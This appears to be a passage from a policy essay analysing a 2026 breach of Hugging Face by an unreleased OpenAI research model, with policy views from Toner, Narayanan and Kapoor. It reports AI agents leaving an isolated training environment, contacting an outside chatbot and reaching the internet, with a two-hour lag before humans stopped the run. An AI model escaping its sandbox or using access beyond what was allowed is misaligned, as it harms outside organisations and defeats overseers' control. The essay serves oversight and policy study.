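OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's models had indeed broken into real organisations during tests, which weakens the argument that one company's culture explains the breach. It doesn't help decide between design and institutions in general, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and also compete with one another, so a fault they all share could come from either.

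The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly left its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in. If that is accurate, the procedure for stopping a run still failed even though the monitoring worked.

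### A breach before any release

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she argues that American policy concentrates on testing models before their release and overlooks how companies use unreleased models themselves. No policy on frontier models required anyone to tell the public or the government about this attack. She suggests running the existing pre-release tests on a company's best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. Later, regulators might work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do inside banks.

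This breach happened during a test, so a rule requiring companies to test their most capable models every quarter would create more opportunities for an escape unless it also covered how they ran the tests, as Klonick's security standards would. Toner's point about disclosure still holds, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both came forward voluntarily and another company might not.

Some officials still think in terms of model releases. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the research model that drove the attack was never meant for release.

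The breach poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment and that slow adoption leaves time to adapt. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not a product and had no customers, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the breach better in the broader sense of deployment used here, because the July test was a deployment, and a careless one. OpenAI has since adopted many of the safeguards they had recommended. But they also expected companies to control their systems out of self-interest. OpenAI protected its customers with safeguards that it didn't apply to its own experiments, where a failure was less visible and, in this case, part of the harm fell on someone else.

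The earliest incidents don't fit neatly into either category because they happened during training runs, before there was a finished model to deploy. Agents first used the message board on 12 May and first reached the internet through the same service on 26 May. Developers now train agents by letting them act on real computers, so an agent's permissions can matter while its weights are still changing.
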